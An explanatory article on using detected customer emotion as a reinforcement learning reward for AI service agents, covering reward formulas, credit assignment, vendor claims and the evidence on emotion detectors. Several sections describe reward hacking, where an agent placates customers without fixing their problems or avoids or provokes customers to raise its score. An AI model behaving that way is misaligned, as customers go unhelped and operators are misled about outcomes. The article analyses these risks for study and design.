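# Training customer service AI on detected customer emotion

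## What does it mean to train a service agent on customers' emotions?

Training customer service AI on detected emotion means using a measurement of how customers seem to feel as the signal the AI learns from. The AI is a service agent, software that handles customers' requests in conversation and may act in company systems, for example by issuing refunds. People who do the same work are called human agents. The measurement comes from an emotion detector, software that assigns an emotion label or a number, called an emotion score, based on a person's face, voice or words.

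AI service agents and tools that detect customer emotion are both already common. Deloitte Digital (2026) surveyed contact centre leaders and found that 35 percent of centres use agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The trade publication CXMToday reports that 78 percent of centres use AI to analyse interactions and 37 percent have tools that detect sentiment and intent in real time. Neither source gives a figure for companies that train an agent on sentiment scores.

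### One contact, several verdicts

Suppose a shop charges a customer twice for an $80 order. She opens the chat by writing that the shop has taken her money twice and she wants it back, and the detector scores her message −1. The service agent apologises, says this must be stressful, and logs the complaint. She writes "ok", which scores 0. The agent thanks her for her patience and promises that the billing team will look into it. She replies that the agent has been very kind, which scores +1, and the chat ends, but nobody refunds the $80.

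Sentiment is how positive or negative a message is, usually coded +1, 0 or −1, and by that measure the contact went about as well as it could. The shift from negative to positive is also ordinary. Yom-Tov, Ashtar and colleagues (2018) found in *Customer Sentiment in Web-Based Service Interactions* that customers' emotions in online service conversations start negative and become positive as the conversation goes on.

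Self-report is what customers say they feel or felt. If asked at the end of the chat, this customer might have said that she was still worried about the money and was only being polite. Satisfaction is her rating of the service, not a momentary emotion. In a survey the next day, she might give four stars because the agent was courteous, or one star because the money is still missing. Resolution means that the problem is solved, whatever she feels or says, and here it is not. Dialogue researchers usually measure resolution as task success, by setting the user a goal in advance and checking whether the conversation met it.

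*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one. Potteiger used a language model to label customers' tone and, separately, estimate their satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5 in 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. One customer reported that a donation had gone out twice, that a request for a refund with proof had produced nothing, and that the whole thing was "a definite run around". The model labelled the tone neutral and estimated satisfaction at 4, but the customer's own rating was 1.

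Ratings can also be too high, at least as a guide to whether the problem was resolved. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, describe a customer of a consumer-goods firm whose order arrived without its largest item. The chat assistant could not fix this and only took down the details. The customer rated the contact 5, but the model had estimated a 2.

The same split appears in official figures. The USPS Office of Inspector General, the US Postal Service's watchdog, examined the service's surveys of callers to its care centres, which took roughly 60 million calls in a year. Nearly 90 percent of respondents were satisfied with the agent they spoke to, but one in three was not satisfied with the experience overall, and fewer than half of those who reached an agent solved their problem. A manager who saw only the agent ratings would have thought the centres were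 doing very well.

### How reinforcement learning uses a reward

A language model picks the words of its reply according to probabilities, so it can answer the same message in many different ways. Training changes those probabilities. In one method, called imitation, engineers adjust the model until its replies resemble those in transcripts of human agents. The model also learns the agents' bad habits this way. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, gives the example of conceding compensation too early.

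Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model tries responses, each response earns a numerical reward, and training makes whatever behaviour earns more reward more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this with its own chat models. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to produce higher-rated responses more often and lower-rated ones less often.

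In the double-charge case, the agent might draft four replies to the customer's first message. One apologises at length, one asks for the order number, one quotes the refund policy and one issues the refund. Each reply needs a score. If the score is the sentiment of the customer's next message, and the apology draws a thank-you while the request for an order number draws an irritated answer, the update makes long apologies slightly more likely and requests for order numbers slightly less likely. After many thousands of such updates, the agent may behave as if an engineer had written a rule about apologies, even though none did.

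A real customer can answer only one of those four replies. Much of this training therefore relies on a simulated customer, a language model that plays the customer during training or testing and often also supplies the emotion score. It can repeat the same complaint as often as needed.

The people who build the system choose what goes into the reward. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) gives equal weight to several components, including dialogue quality, compliance with company policy and the agent's use of its software tools, and a smaller weight to correct formatting. Gao and colleagues have a simulated customer score each finished conversation on the resolution status and the customer's final emotional state, and they subtract a penalty for costly actions such as compensation. OpenAI notes that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights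 shapes the resulting behaviour.

### Why companies want a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is hard to measure, such as whether a customer's problem was resolved. The shop's payment system records whether a refund went out, but many contacts leave no such record, and a customer who stops writing may have solved the problem or given up. The usual proxy has been the satisfaction survey, which few customers fill in.

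Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* (CSAT means "customer satisfaction score") reports on companies that use the survey tool of Fin's parent firm, the software company Intercom. Those companies sent surveys after 39 percent of conversations, and customers returned 21 percent of the surveys, so about 8 percent of conversations were rated. Potteiger found ratings on 5.55 percent of the fundraising platform's conversations. At the consumer-goods firm, Hong and Potteiger counted 537 ratings among 8,880 contacts, or 6 percent. Fin sells an automatic score, and the other two papers come from Dimension Labs, whose platform did the scoring in them, so both companies have an interest in making surveys look poor. Still, a response rate is a simple count, and the three rates are similar.

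The customers who do answer may also be unrepresentative. Hong and Potteiger's model estimated average satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5 for contacts with a rating and 2.91 for those without. This comparison is less reliable than the response rates, because the researchers could check the model's estimates only for the minority of customers who had left a rating.

Surveys are sparse, and they arrive only after the conversation. *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service* (Liang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2021) explains that customers rate only the whole session, but a company that wants a person to step in while an unhappy customer is still in the chat needs an estimate of satisfaction at every turn.

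The shortage of ratings is an even bigger problem for training. Potteiger's 70,450 conversations, spread over about six months, had 3,911 ratings, and only 355 of those were a 3 or lower. An agent that learned from ratings alone would have had 355 examples of failure, with no indication of which reply had caused the trouble. About half of the conversations had eight to twelve messages and most of the others were longer, so a detector that scored every customer message would have produced several hundred thousand scores, each tied to a particular message.

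Emotion is also a reasonable proxy to use, since it carries information about how customers judge the service. In *Affect-as-Information*, Ashtar, Yom-Tov and colleagues ran automatic sentiment analysis on 23,645 service chats containing 301,280 messages, and showed that the emotions customers and employees displayed could be used to estimate satisfaction after the chat. Some companies use another proxy, the approval signal, which is a reaction that a user deliberately sends, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. An emotion detector instead relies on inference from messages that the customer wrote for some other purpose.

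### Four uses of an emotion score

Most companies that buy emotion detection use it for reporting. Google Cloud's contact centre software scores each customer turn between −1 and 1 and shows managers an average for every human agent. A similar product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, covers conversations with AI as well as with staff, according to its manual, *Analyze conversations using conversational analytics in Connect Customer Contact Lens*. Managers can receive an email when a live chat turns negative and then join the chat. They can also search past contacts by a score from −5 to +5, for instance to find those that ended badly.

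In **routing**, emotion scores determine who deals with the customer. AWS's *Analyzing the sentiment of user utterances in conversations with your bot* suggests having a bot hand the conversation to a human agent once sentiment is negative. Microsoft's *Use sentiment prediction-based model in work classification (preview)* describes a feature that sorts customers into seven categories, from very positive to very negative, and lets a company write rules that send each category to the staff best equipped for it.

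**Adapting** a reply in the moment is a newer use. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists "affective dialog" among the features for building voice agents, in which the model changes its style and tone to match the expression in the user's speech. Developers turn it on with a single setting, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*. The emotion is an input that affects the next reply but does not change the underlying model.

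The remaining use of detected emotion is as a **training reward**. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) proposed using user sentiment as an immediate reward in reinforcement learning, on the grounds that sentiment is "a direct reflection of user satisfaction". *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a language model with a reward that depends on the simulated user's next emotion.

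The results of this training can look like good service. In one scenario from *EIBench* (2026), a test and training method for handling other people's emotions, a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase and threatens bad reviews. The policy allows refunds only within 14 days. Before training, the model repeated the policy at every turn, and the customer ended up angrier than at the start, for a reward of −0.81. The trained model named the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a concrete fix within the policy. The customer accepted, and the reward was +0.38.

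The agent learns to raise the emotion score only when the score is used as a training reward, and training can then make the detector's mistakes more common. Suppose a detector labels every "thank you" as happiness. On a dashboard, this mistake inflates the average score by a roughly constant amount. In a routing rule, it sends some unhappy customers to the wrong queue. In training, replies that draw a thank-you earn more reward, so the agent produces more of them and the number of mistaken scores increases. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's intended purpose.

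People can be in a similar position when their employer attaches consequences to a report. Software already tracks the tone and emotion of calls to monitor staff and suggest what they should say (Equitable Growth, 2026). Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found that some employers used AI assessments of calls, including predicted customer feedback scores, only for coaching, while others used them directly in performance evaluations. A human agent whose evaluation depends on the score also has a reason to try to raise it, though one who knows that the refund never went out can at least object.

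### The two gaps

Between an emotion score and a solved problem lie two separate gaps.

One gap is between the detector's score and what the customer feels. The customer with the double charge wrote something kind while still worried about her money, and the detector scored the kindness. People may write something other than what they feel out of sarcasm, habit or good manners, and the software can also misread what they write. Better detectors might narrow this gap.

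The other is the gap between feeling and resolution, which better detection would not close. Even if the customer really was relieved and the detector was right to output +1, the shop would still have her $80. Improving a customer's mood without advancing resolution is placating. It counts as reward hacking if the company chose the emotion score as a proxy for solved problems, but not if the company wanted only calmer customers.

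A correct answer can also annoy a customer. Suppose the second charge is a temporary hold that the bank will release in five days, and the agent correctly explains that nobody can speed this up. The customer may be annoyed, and a perfect detector would record her annoyance even though the agent answered correctly. *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019) raised this problem early, advising that a dialogue system that has to deliver bad news should not treat the negative emotion it expects as a negative reward. To follow that advice, a system needs to know when the bad news was warranted, and it can't learn that from an emotion score.

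When a model plays the customer, there is no human feeling behind the emotion score. Whether the score matches how a real customer would feel then depends on whether the model reacts as a real person would, and it can react wrongly in ways that no emotion detector would reveal. For example, the simulated customer may forgive a missing refund after two kind sentences.

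## How is an emotion score turned into a reward?

A detector gives the customer's message an emotion label or a set of probabilities. A formula converts that output into a numerical reward. The training program credits the reward to one or more of the agent's earlier replies, then updates the agent to make those replies more or less likely in similar situations.

### An early system for bus times

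Weiyan Shi and Zhou Yu carried out all four steps in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, using recordings of people asking an automated system for bus times. They labelled the callers' sentiment by hand in 517 turns, marking 253 as negative, 254 as neutral and only 10 as positive. With these labels they trained a detector on the sound of the voice, the words, and features of the dialogue such as interruptions, button presses and repeated questions.

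The detector's predicted sentiment first served as an input, along with the conversation, to a model that learned by imitation. The share of conversations in which the model chose every action correctly rose from 6.05 to 6.55 percent.

They then used sentiment as a reward, with simulated callers. The usual reward for such a system was +20 for completing the task, −10 for failing and −1 for every other turn, to keep conversations short. In turns where the caller's behaviour gave the detector something to work with, Shi and Yu replaced the −1 with this formula:

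reward = −5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

Each P is the probability the detector assigns to that sentiment. If the detector gives 80 percent to negative, 15 to neutral and 5 to positive, the reward is −4 − 0.15 + 0.5, or −3.65. If it is certain the caller is neutral, the reward is −1, the same as before.

After 10,000 training conversations, the best version completed 94.3 percent of tasks, compared with 92.4 percent for the version trained with the usual reward. It also learned faster, succeeding about 60 percent of the time halfway through training, compared with 55 percent, and its conversations were shorter.

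Little of this reward came from emotion, though. The simulated callers had no voices and spoke in placeholders, so the detector had to rely on dialogue features, which the researchers sampled from real calls that had reached a similar point. They found a match for only 36 percent of turns. In the best version, an unmatched turn lost 2.5 points if the agent had repeated a question and 1 point if it had not, and an interruption took off 1 more. The agent was therefore largely learning not to repeat questions, which is sensible, but a designer could have written that penalty without an emotion detector. Raising the repetition penalty from 2.5 points to 10 lowered the success rate by a large margin.

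The formula does not count the caller's reaction to the final answer. In a sample conversation, the system ends by reporting that no bus matches the request, and it still earns the full 20 points. A service agent rewarded this way would lose no points if a correct but unwelcome answer disappointed the caller.

Two turns in which delight is detected with full certainty earn the agent as much reward as completing the task. This hardly mattered with callers asking about bus times, who were almost never delighted, but an agent that could reliably please people would earn more by prolonging the conversation.

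### Tying an emotion to an action

A message can express feelings that have nothing to do with the agent. *NARLE* (Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for an assistant that schedules meetings by email. A user might complain that the assistant cancelled a meeting it should have moved, and then complain about the quarterly budget. The system first picks out the sentences that express emotion about the assistant's task. A classifier then labels the emotion as positive, neutral or negative, which gives a reward of +1, 0 or −1 for the assistant's previous action.

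The update uses a standard method called REINFORCE:

change in the model ∝ reward × gradient of ln P(chosen action)

The gradient is the direction of adjustment that makes the model more likely to choose the same action again. A reward of +1 moves the model in that direction, −1 moves it the opposite way, and 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose the assistant gave "cancel" a probability of 50 percent, "modify" 30 percent and "other" 20 percent, and then cancelled the meeting. With a step size of 0.1, one annoyed reply (−1) lowers the probability of cancelling to about 48 percent, and one pleased reply (+1) raises it to about 52 percent. The method needs many messages because each one changes the probabilities only slightly.

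Zhou and colleagues started with a classifier trained on few labelled examples, which was about 63 percent accurate, and report improvements of up to 43 percent from emotion feedback. When only 15 percent of users gave feedback, the model still reached similar accuracy, after enough turns, to when all of them did. When a third of the feedback from that 15 percent was wrong, the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. On a harder task with six possible actions, the model with the partly wrong feedback finished nearly 10 points below the other two conditions, which reached roughly 70 percent.

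These tests measured how much noise the method can tolerate, but the researchers chose the noise themselves. They trained the detector on customer emails with emotional sentences inserted at random positions, and they assumed the feedback rates. Apart from the deliberate errors, they assumed that the user's emotion correctly showed whether the assistant's action was right, but real customers can be annoyed by a correct action. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that consistently favour one kind of reply would teach the assistant to use it.

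Some later systems track emotion during training without making it the reward. *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer the user's emotion at each turn and passes it to the agent to help it choose its next move. Another language model, called a critic, provides the reward by scoring both progress on the task and emotional fit.

### Final level or change

For whole conversations, a designer has to decide what to compare the emotion score with. Suppose the score runs from 0 for a furious customer to 100 for a delighted one. The simplest reward uses only the level at the end:

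reward = final score ÷ 100

Another option rewards the change after each reply:

reward for a reply = (score after it − score before it) ÷ 100

These changes add up over a conversation to the final score minus the starting score, divided by 100, because the intermediate scores cancel out. The two forms can rank the same conversations very differently.

| Customer | Score at start | Score at end | Reward for final level | Total reward for change |
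|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

Under the final-level reward, the agent gets the most reward for customer B, although it did almost nothing for her. It gets the same reward for customers A and C, even though it calmed one and upset the other. If the agent can influence whom it serves, for instance by passing difficult customers to human agents, it can increase its reward by avoiding those who start angry. If it can't, the starting mood just adds noise to the reward.

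If the reward is the change in score, the agent can instead gain more from customers who start angry. A customer who starts at 20 can yield a reward of up to 0.80, while one who starts at 80 can yield at most 0.20.

An agent gains no extra reward by provoking a customer and then soothing her, as long as falls in her score count as much as rises. A customer who goes from 50 down to 20 and then up to 60 yields −0.30 and +0.40, for a total of +0.10, the same as one who goes straight from 50 to 60. If the designer counted only rises, provoking her first would increase the reward. A similar problem arises when each contact is scored separately, because a customer who comes back angry that nobody fixed her problem gives the agent another chance to be rewarded for raising her score.

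*EIBench* combines the two forms. It scores the final state relative to the starting state, on a scale fitted to each scenario. The starting state counts as 0, a realistic success as +1 and a clear failure as −1. For example, a customer's negative emotion might start at 75 out of 100, with success set at 30 and failure at 95. If the conversation ends at 48, she has moved 27 of the 45 points towards success, and the score is +0.6. If it ends at 85, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards failure, and the score is −0.5. The reward is the average of this score and a similar one for the relationship, meaning how far she trusts the agent and is willing to engage with it.

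On this scale, the agent can earn no more reward from an angry customer than from a calm one, and it earns nothing extra for pleasing a customer beyond the success point. In scenarios where the agent has to refuse a request, the success point can be a less frustrated customer who is still willing to talk, so a justified refusal can earn the full reward.

But someone has to decide beforehand how content each customer ought to be. For *EIBench*, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed these reference points and a second model checked them. The formula also has no term for whether the agent followed the rules or solved the problem, so whether giving in to an unjustified demand raises the reward depends on how the simulated customer reacts.

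### Comparison with other replies

The form common in recent work on language models compares several attempts at the same situation. Its best-known version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

normalised reward = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose each of the four possible replies to the customer with the double charge is scored by the emotion in her next message. The long apology gets +1, the request for an order number gets −1, and quoting the refund policy gets 0. Issuing the refund also gets 0, because she writes only that she will check her bank account.

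The mean of +1, 0, 0 and −1 is 0. The squared differences from the mean are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing the rewards by this gives normalised rewards of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update again favours the apology over the request for an order number, and it neither rewards nor penalises the refund.

If all four replies had received the same score, every difference from the mean would be zero. The model would learn nothing from them, even if only one had solved the problem.

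The comparison removes the effect of the customer's starting mood, so the agent gains no reward just because a customer started out angry or calm. If an angrier customer scores every reply one point lower, the mean also drops by one point and the normalised rewards stay the same.

The model can earn a positive reward for its least bad reply even when no reply pleased the customer. For example, scores of 0, −1, −1 and −1 become rewards of +1.73 for the first reply and −0.58 for each of the others.

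Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Rewards of 0.54, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 are normalised to +1.73 and −0.58, the same values a much larger gap would produce, although a gap of 0.04 may be noise in the simulator. *EIBench* therefore never divides by less than 0.1, which reduces these values to +0.3 and −0.1.

### Which reply gets the credit

A customer who has just found a double charge is already angry at the shop before the agent replies. If the training program counts that anger against the agent's first reply, it penalises the agent for a mistake in the payment system. The filter in *NARLE* might not catch this anger, since it concerns the agent's task.

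Rewarding changes in the score handles existing anger better, because the anger the customer already had cancels out. But events between messages can also change the score. If the customer checks her bank account during the chat and finds a third charge, her score drops and the agent is penalized for its latest reply.

The program also has to divide credit among the agent's replies. With a single reward at the end, every reply gets the same credit, so a rude second reply is rewarded for a good apology four turns later. RLVER, which trains a model on a simulated user's emotion scores, assigns credit this way, according to *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

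*EIBench* keeps the reward for the whole conversation and adds an adjustment for each reply:

credit = normalised reward for the conversation + 15 × (this reply's change − average change per reply)

A reply's change is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the improvement in the relationship, each divided by 100. Suppose a conversation has a normalised reward of 1.0 and its three replies produced changes of +0.02, −0.04 and +0.08. The average change is +0.02, so the first reply keeps a credit of 1.0, the second drops to 0.1 and the third rises to 1.9. These adjustments always add up to zero within a conversation, so they shift credit between replies without changing the conversation's total.

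The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,009 scenarios and tested it on another 213. On a scale where 100 would mean full success in every conversation, its score rose from −22.4 to +22.4. They then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | −22.4 |
| Full method | +22.4 |
| Without the floor of 0.1 | +14.4 |
| Without subtracting the average change | +10.0 |
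| Without any credit for individual replies | −4.9 |

Credit for individual replies made the biggest difference, especially in scenarios where an outside event has upset the user and the agent has to offer comfort. Without this credit, the score in those scenarios fell from +43.5 to −6.2. The hardest scenarios were those in which the user puts pressure on the agent. All 15 untrained models in the comparison left these users worse off than at the start. The trained model scored +0.2, so on average it left them about where they began.

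Part of the improvement was specific to the simulator used in training. When a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played the users, the trained model scored +16.6 overall.

Bo and colleagues instead assign credit to a reply by simulating the conversation that follows it. They work on emotional support for people with personal problems, and their simulated user has two scores, one for emotional relief and one for progress in understanding the situation. At a given point in the conversation, the model drafts four replies. For each one, the program resets the simulated user to the same mental state, continues the conversation and measures how far both scores have moved. It then compares the four results using the group formula.

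Looking more than one turn ahead can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose the customer with the double charge has an emotion score of 30 out of 100. Asking for her order number irritates her and lowers the score to 25, but it lets the agent issue the refund in its next reply, which raises the score to 70. Apologizing instead raises the score to 45, where it stays. The apology therefore scores 20 points higher after one turn but 25 points lower after two.

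Bo and colleagues got their best results by looking two turns ahead. A longer horizon brought in noise from later replies.

Their method also combines the two scores, with weights that depend on what the user needs at the time. A user who is very agitated or very subdued mainly needs comfort, so comfort gets more weight. Guidance gets more weight when the user is in between and more open to it.

When one score rises and the other falls, however, each gets a weight of 0.5. For example, if a user's need for comfort has a weight of 0.9, a reply that improves emotional relief by 0.6 but reduces understanding by 0.2 would get a reward of 0.52 under the usual weights. With equal weights it gets 0.2, so soothing a user at the expense of understanding earns much less.

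The average of the two scores was 58.91 for the untrained model, 66.88 for RLVER and 79.09 for the new method. The new method's average fell to 75.43 when it looked only one turn ahead, and to 74.51 when it used fixed equal weights.

These scores came from the same simulator that provided the rewards, which favours a method designed around it. The new method's lead over RLVER was smaller, at 73.35 against 69.85, with simulated users whose needs shifted in other ways. Four human annotators compared complete conversations and preferred the new method's on most dimensions.

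Both solutions depend on simulation. A company that learns only from live conversations sees how a customer reacts to one reply and can't return her to her earlier state of mind to test another. It therefore can't directly compare four replies to the same customer, but it can still reward the level of the emotion score or the change in it, or label each reaction as *NARLE* does.

### What companies say they do

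Vendors have publicly shown interest in this kind of training, but their statements are much less specific than the research. Fin's *Reinforcement Learning*, a glossary entry from a company that sells a service agent, lists customer service feedback that reinforcement learning can use, such as satisfaction ratings, sentiment scores, whether the issue was solved, corrections by human agents, and handling time. According to the entry, Fin uses reinforcement learning alongside human oversight, but the entry does not specify which of these signals go into Fin's reward, or with what weights.

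Hume AI, which develops voice AI and measures emotional expression, has come closer to claiming that its product learns from customers' emotions. An older product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, says the company's voice agent "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The page describes no training method and reports no results for this.

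Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ* suggests that developers could use expression measurements to fine-tune a model. Its example is an AI tutor that learns from expressions predicting students' performance and well-being. The FAQ also warns that the scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". Hume scheduled the API to close in June 2026.

The company has more recently described a different kind of reward. In January 2026, Baum's *Building Voice Models Is No Longer a Modeling Problem* presented a "gym" for training voice models, whose test situations include customer service. Developers use it to collect people's preferences between versions of a model's speech.

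In July, Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* described a reward based on how human listeners judge the agent's delivery, including whether it suited the moment and responded to what the user's voice conveyed. This reward would penalise an agent for sounding cheerful while giving bad news, whereas a reward based on the customer's emotion might penalise it for giving the bad news at all. Hume also wants to keep this reward separate from the one for completing the task, so that an agent cannot make up for abandoning a task by sounding warm.

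The phrase "reinforcement learning from human expression" can blur this distinction. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, uses it for Hume AI's method, which its profile describes as refining the model's output according to the preferred qualities of a voice. Hume AI gives much the same account of how it trained its voice model EVI 3. But the phrase sounds as if the model learns from the expressions of the people it talks to.

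Marketplace (2024) reported that Lawyer.com was using Hume's technology to improve a phone line. Hume reports on its product page that a model using callers' voices classified the quality of Lawyer.com's support calls with fewer errors than one using language alone. These reports are evidence that a company measured expression in real calls, but they don't show that anyone used callers' emotions to train an agent.

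In these statements, neither Fin nor Hume documents a live service agent that was trained on its customers' detected emotions. Other vendors may have trained one, and Fin and Hume may have done so without publishing the details. The closest published case is *NARLE*, which used customer emails from a Microsoft preview service, but the researchers inserted the emotional reactions themselves.

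## Do emotion detectors measure what customers feel?

An agent rewarded according to an emotion detector's scores can learn to please customers only if those scores reflect how customers feel. Research suggests they do so loosely. Faces, voices and words all carry some information about emotion, and averages over many people can be fairly accurate, but a reading of one person at one moment is often wrong. Developers also tend to train detectors to match the judgements of outside observers, who are also guessing what the person feels.

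### What a valid measure needs

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines whether anyone can infer a person's emotion from facial movements. It sets out four conditions for doing so, which apply just as well to tone of voice or writing style.

A sign of emotion is reliable if people who have the emotion usually show it. If most angry customers typed in capital letters, capitals would be a reliable sign of anger. A sign is specific if people rarely show it without having the emotion. Capitals would not be specific to anger if many calm customers left caps lock on. A sign generalises if both patterns hold for other people, situations and cultures. It is valid if independent evidence confirms that people who show it have the emotion.

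Reliability concerns the probability of the sign given the emotion, P(capitals | anger). A detector has to infer the emotion from the sign, which psychologists call a reverse inference, so it estimates P(anger | capitals). Even if every angry customer typed in capitals, P(anger | capitals) would be low if thousands of calm customers did the same.

Barrett and colleagues treat reliability and specificity rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.

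Validity is the hardest condition to check because no instrument measures anger directly. Heart rate and similar bodily measures do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Researchers therefore rely on their own view of what a situation should make people feel, on observers' opinions, or on self-report. Self-report is also imperfect, because people may not notice an emotion or may be unable to put it into words. Barrett and colleagues note that scientists often describe agreement between such judgements as accuracy. A company that buys a "highly accurate" detector therefore needs to know whose judgements its results were compared with.

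### Smiles and scowls

Most customer service happens by phone or in writing, but much of the debate about detecting emotion has centred on faces. The review by Barrett and colleagues draws on a meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, people made the expected face, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness, in only 19 percent of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 15 to 25 percent depending on the emotion, which is weak reliability at best. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when angry. At other times they may cry, smile or widen their eyes.

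The review gives no overall figure for specificity, because most studies did not report how often people made the expected face without having the emotion, but it does describe some clear failures. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 smiled with raised cheeks and wrinkled eye corners, which many psychologists have regarded as a sign of real happiness. All 8 were interacting with someone at the time. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he or she reported being. Customers may similarly say "thank you" for the sake of the person they are dealing with.

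*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) measured reliability and specificity using 604 published photographs of actors acting out detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people rated the emotions in the scenarios without seeing the photographs, and three experts coded the muscle movements in each face.

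The actors scowled in about 30 percent of the angry scenarios, and only about half of all scowls belonged to angry scenarios. A detector that treated every scowl as anger would have missed about 70 percent of the angry scenarios and been wrong about half the times it reported anger. When the researchers kept only the most intense scenarios, the average share of misleading faces across nine emotions rose from 58 to 77 percent, possibly because intense situations evoke several emotions at once.

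These photographs were posed, so they show how actors convey emotion rather than how people look when they feel it. But actors have good reason to make an emotion easy to recognize, and the 30 percent figure is close to estimates for people who are really angry.

The researchers in the study coded the faces by hand because their experts found that software systematically misread certain muscle movements. A detector can therefore misidentify a facial movement, even before it interprets what a scowl means.

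The researchers also asked people to rate the photographs with or without the scenario. Ratings of the two together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The scenario influenced viewers' ratings more than the face did. For the customer who was charged twice, the billing record may be a better guide to her mood than a camera.

### The case for richer expressions

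Other psychologists draw a more favourable conclusion from the same meta-analytic research. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to a later version of the meta-analysis, argues that the link between faces and emotions is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that the meta-analysis left some relevant research out of its main calculations, such as studies that follow the same person through several emotions, and that including this research would have produced a stronger estimate of the link.

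The two readings are compatible. The version of the meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite, which covers 47 studies, found an average correlation of 0.32 between the intensity of the expected facial expression and a measure of the emotion. That is a substantial effect by the standards of psychology, and good evidence that facial expressions and feelings are related. But squaring the correlation shows that one accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in the other, far too little to tell what an individual feels from their face.

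In *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside the 2019 review, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two other psychologists make the broader objection that research has concentrated too heavily on six emotions and one standard face for each. *Semantic Space Theory*, a later summary of this approach, describes emotional life as blends of 20 or more kinds of emotion, with no sharp boundaries between them. If that is right, a study limited to scowls will miss much of what an angry face conveys.

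Several very large studies support this view. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to match expressions with situations such as weddings and sports competitions. The associations were 70 percent preserved across 12 world regions. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries imitated faces from photographs and rated what each one expressed. The study identified 28 dimensions of meaning, with strong evidence that 21 were universal.

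Neither result shows what the people in the pictures felt. Brooks and colleagues state that they studied what faces convey to others, not which movements prove an underlying emotion. A detector trained on such data may be very good at predicting how a customer would look to other people without measuring how she feels.

A third study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), did compare faces with self-report. The researchers recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos of subjects ranging from births and funerals to practical jokes. Participants chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt, and the researchers tried to predict those choices from the participants' faces.

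The predictions were good for averages. The combined expressions of everyone who watched a video predicted the average reported emotion with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's reaction were only modestly accurate. A single American viewer's reaction captured 14.5 percent of the variation in the average expression, and a single Japanese viewer's captured 3.1 percent.

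The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, after people in pilot tests mentioned holding back their reactions. Customers get no such instruction, and they are communicating with a company that can refuse their request. Hume AI, which took part in both this study and the one by Brooks and colleagues, had a commercial interest in the results because it developed expression measurement as a product.

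Both sides accept that facial movements carry meaning, that people link them to emotions more often than chance, and that six facial expressions don't simply correspond to six emotions. Keltner himself has written, with a co-author, that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between particular facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. *Mapping the Passions* recommends measuring voice, posture and head movements along with the face.

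Researchers disagree about why expressions vary so much. One camp holds that each emotion has a typical expression, which habits, manners and culture then modify. If so, a detector with enough data could in principle correct for those influences. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) argues that a facial movement has no emotional meaning of its own and gets its meaning from everything around it. It gives the example of a photograph of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror but is actually Serena Williams celebrating a victory over her sister.

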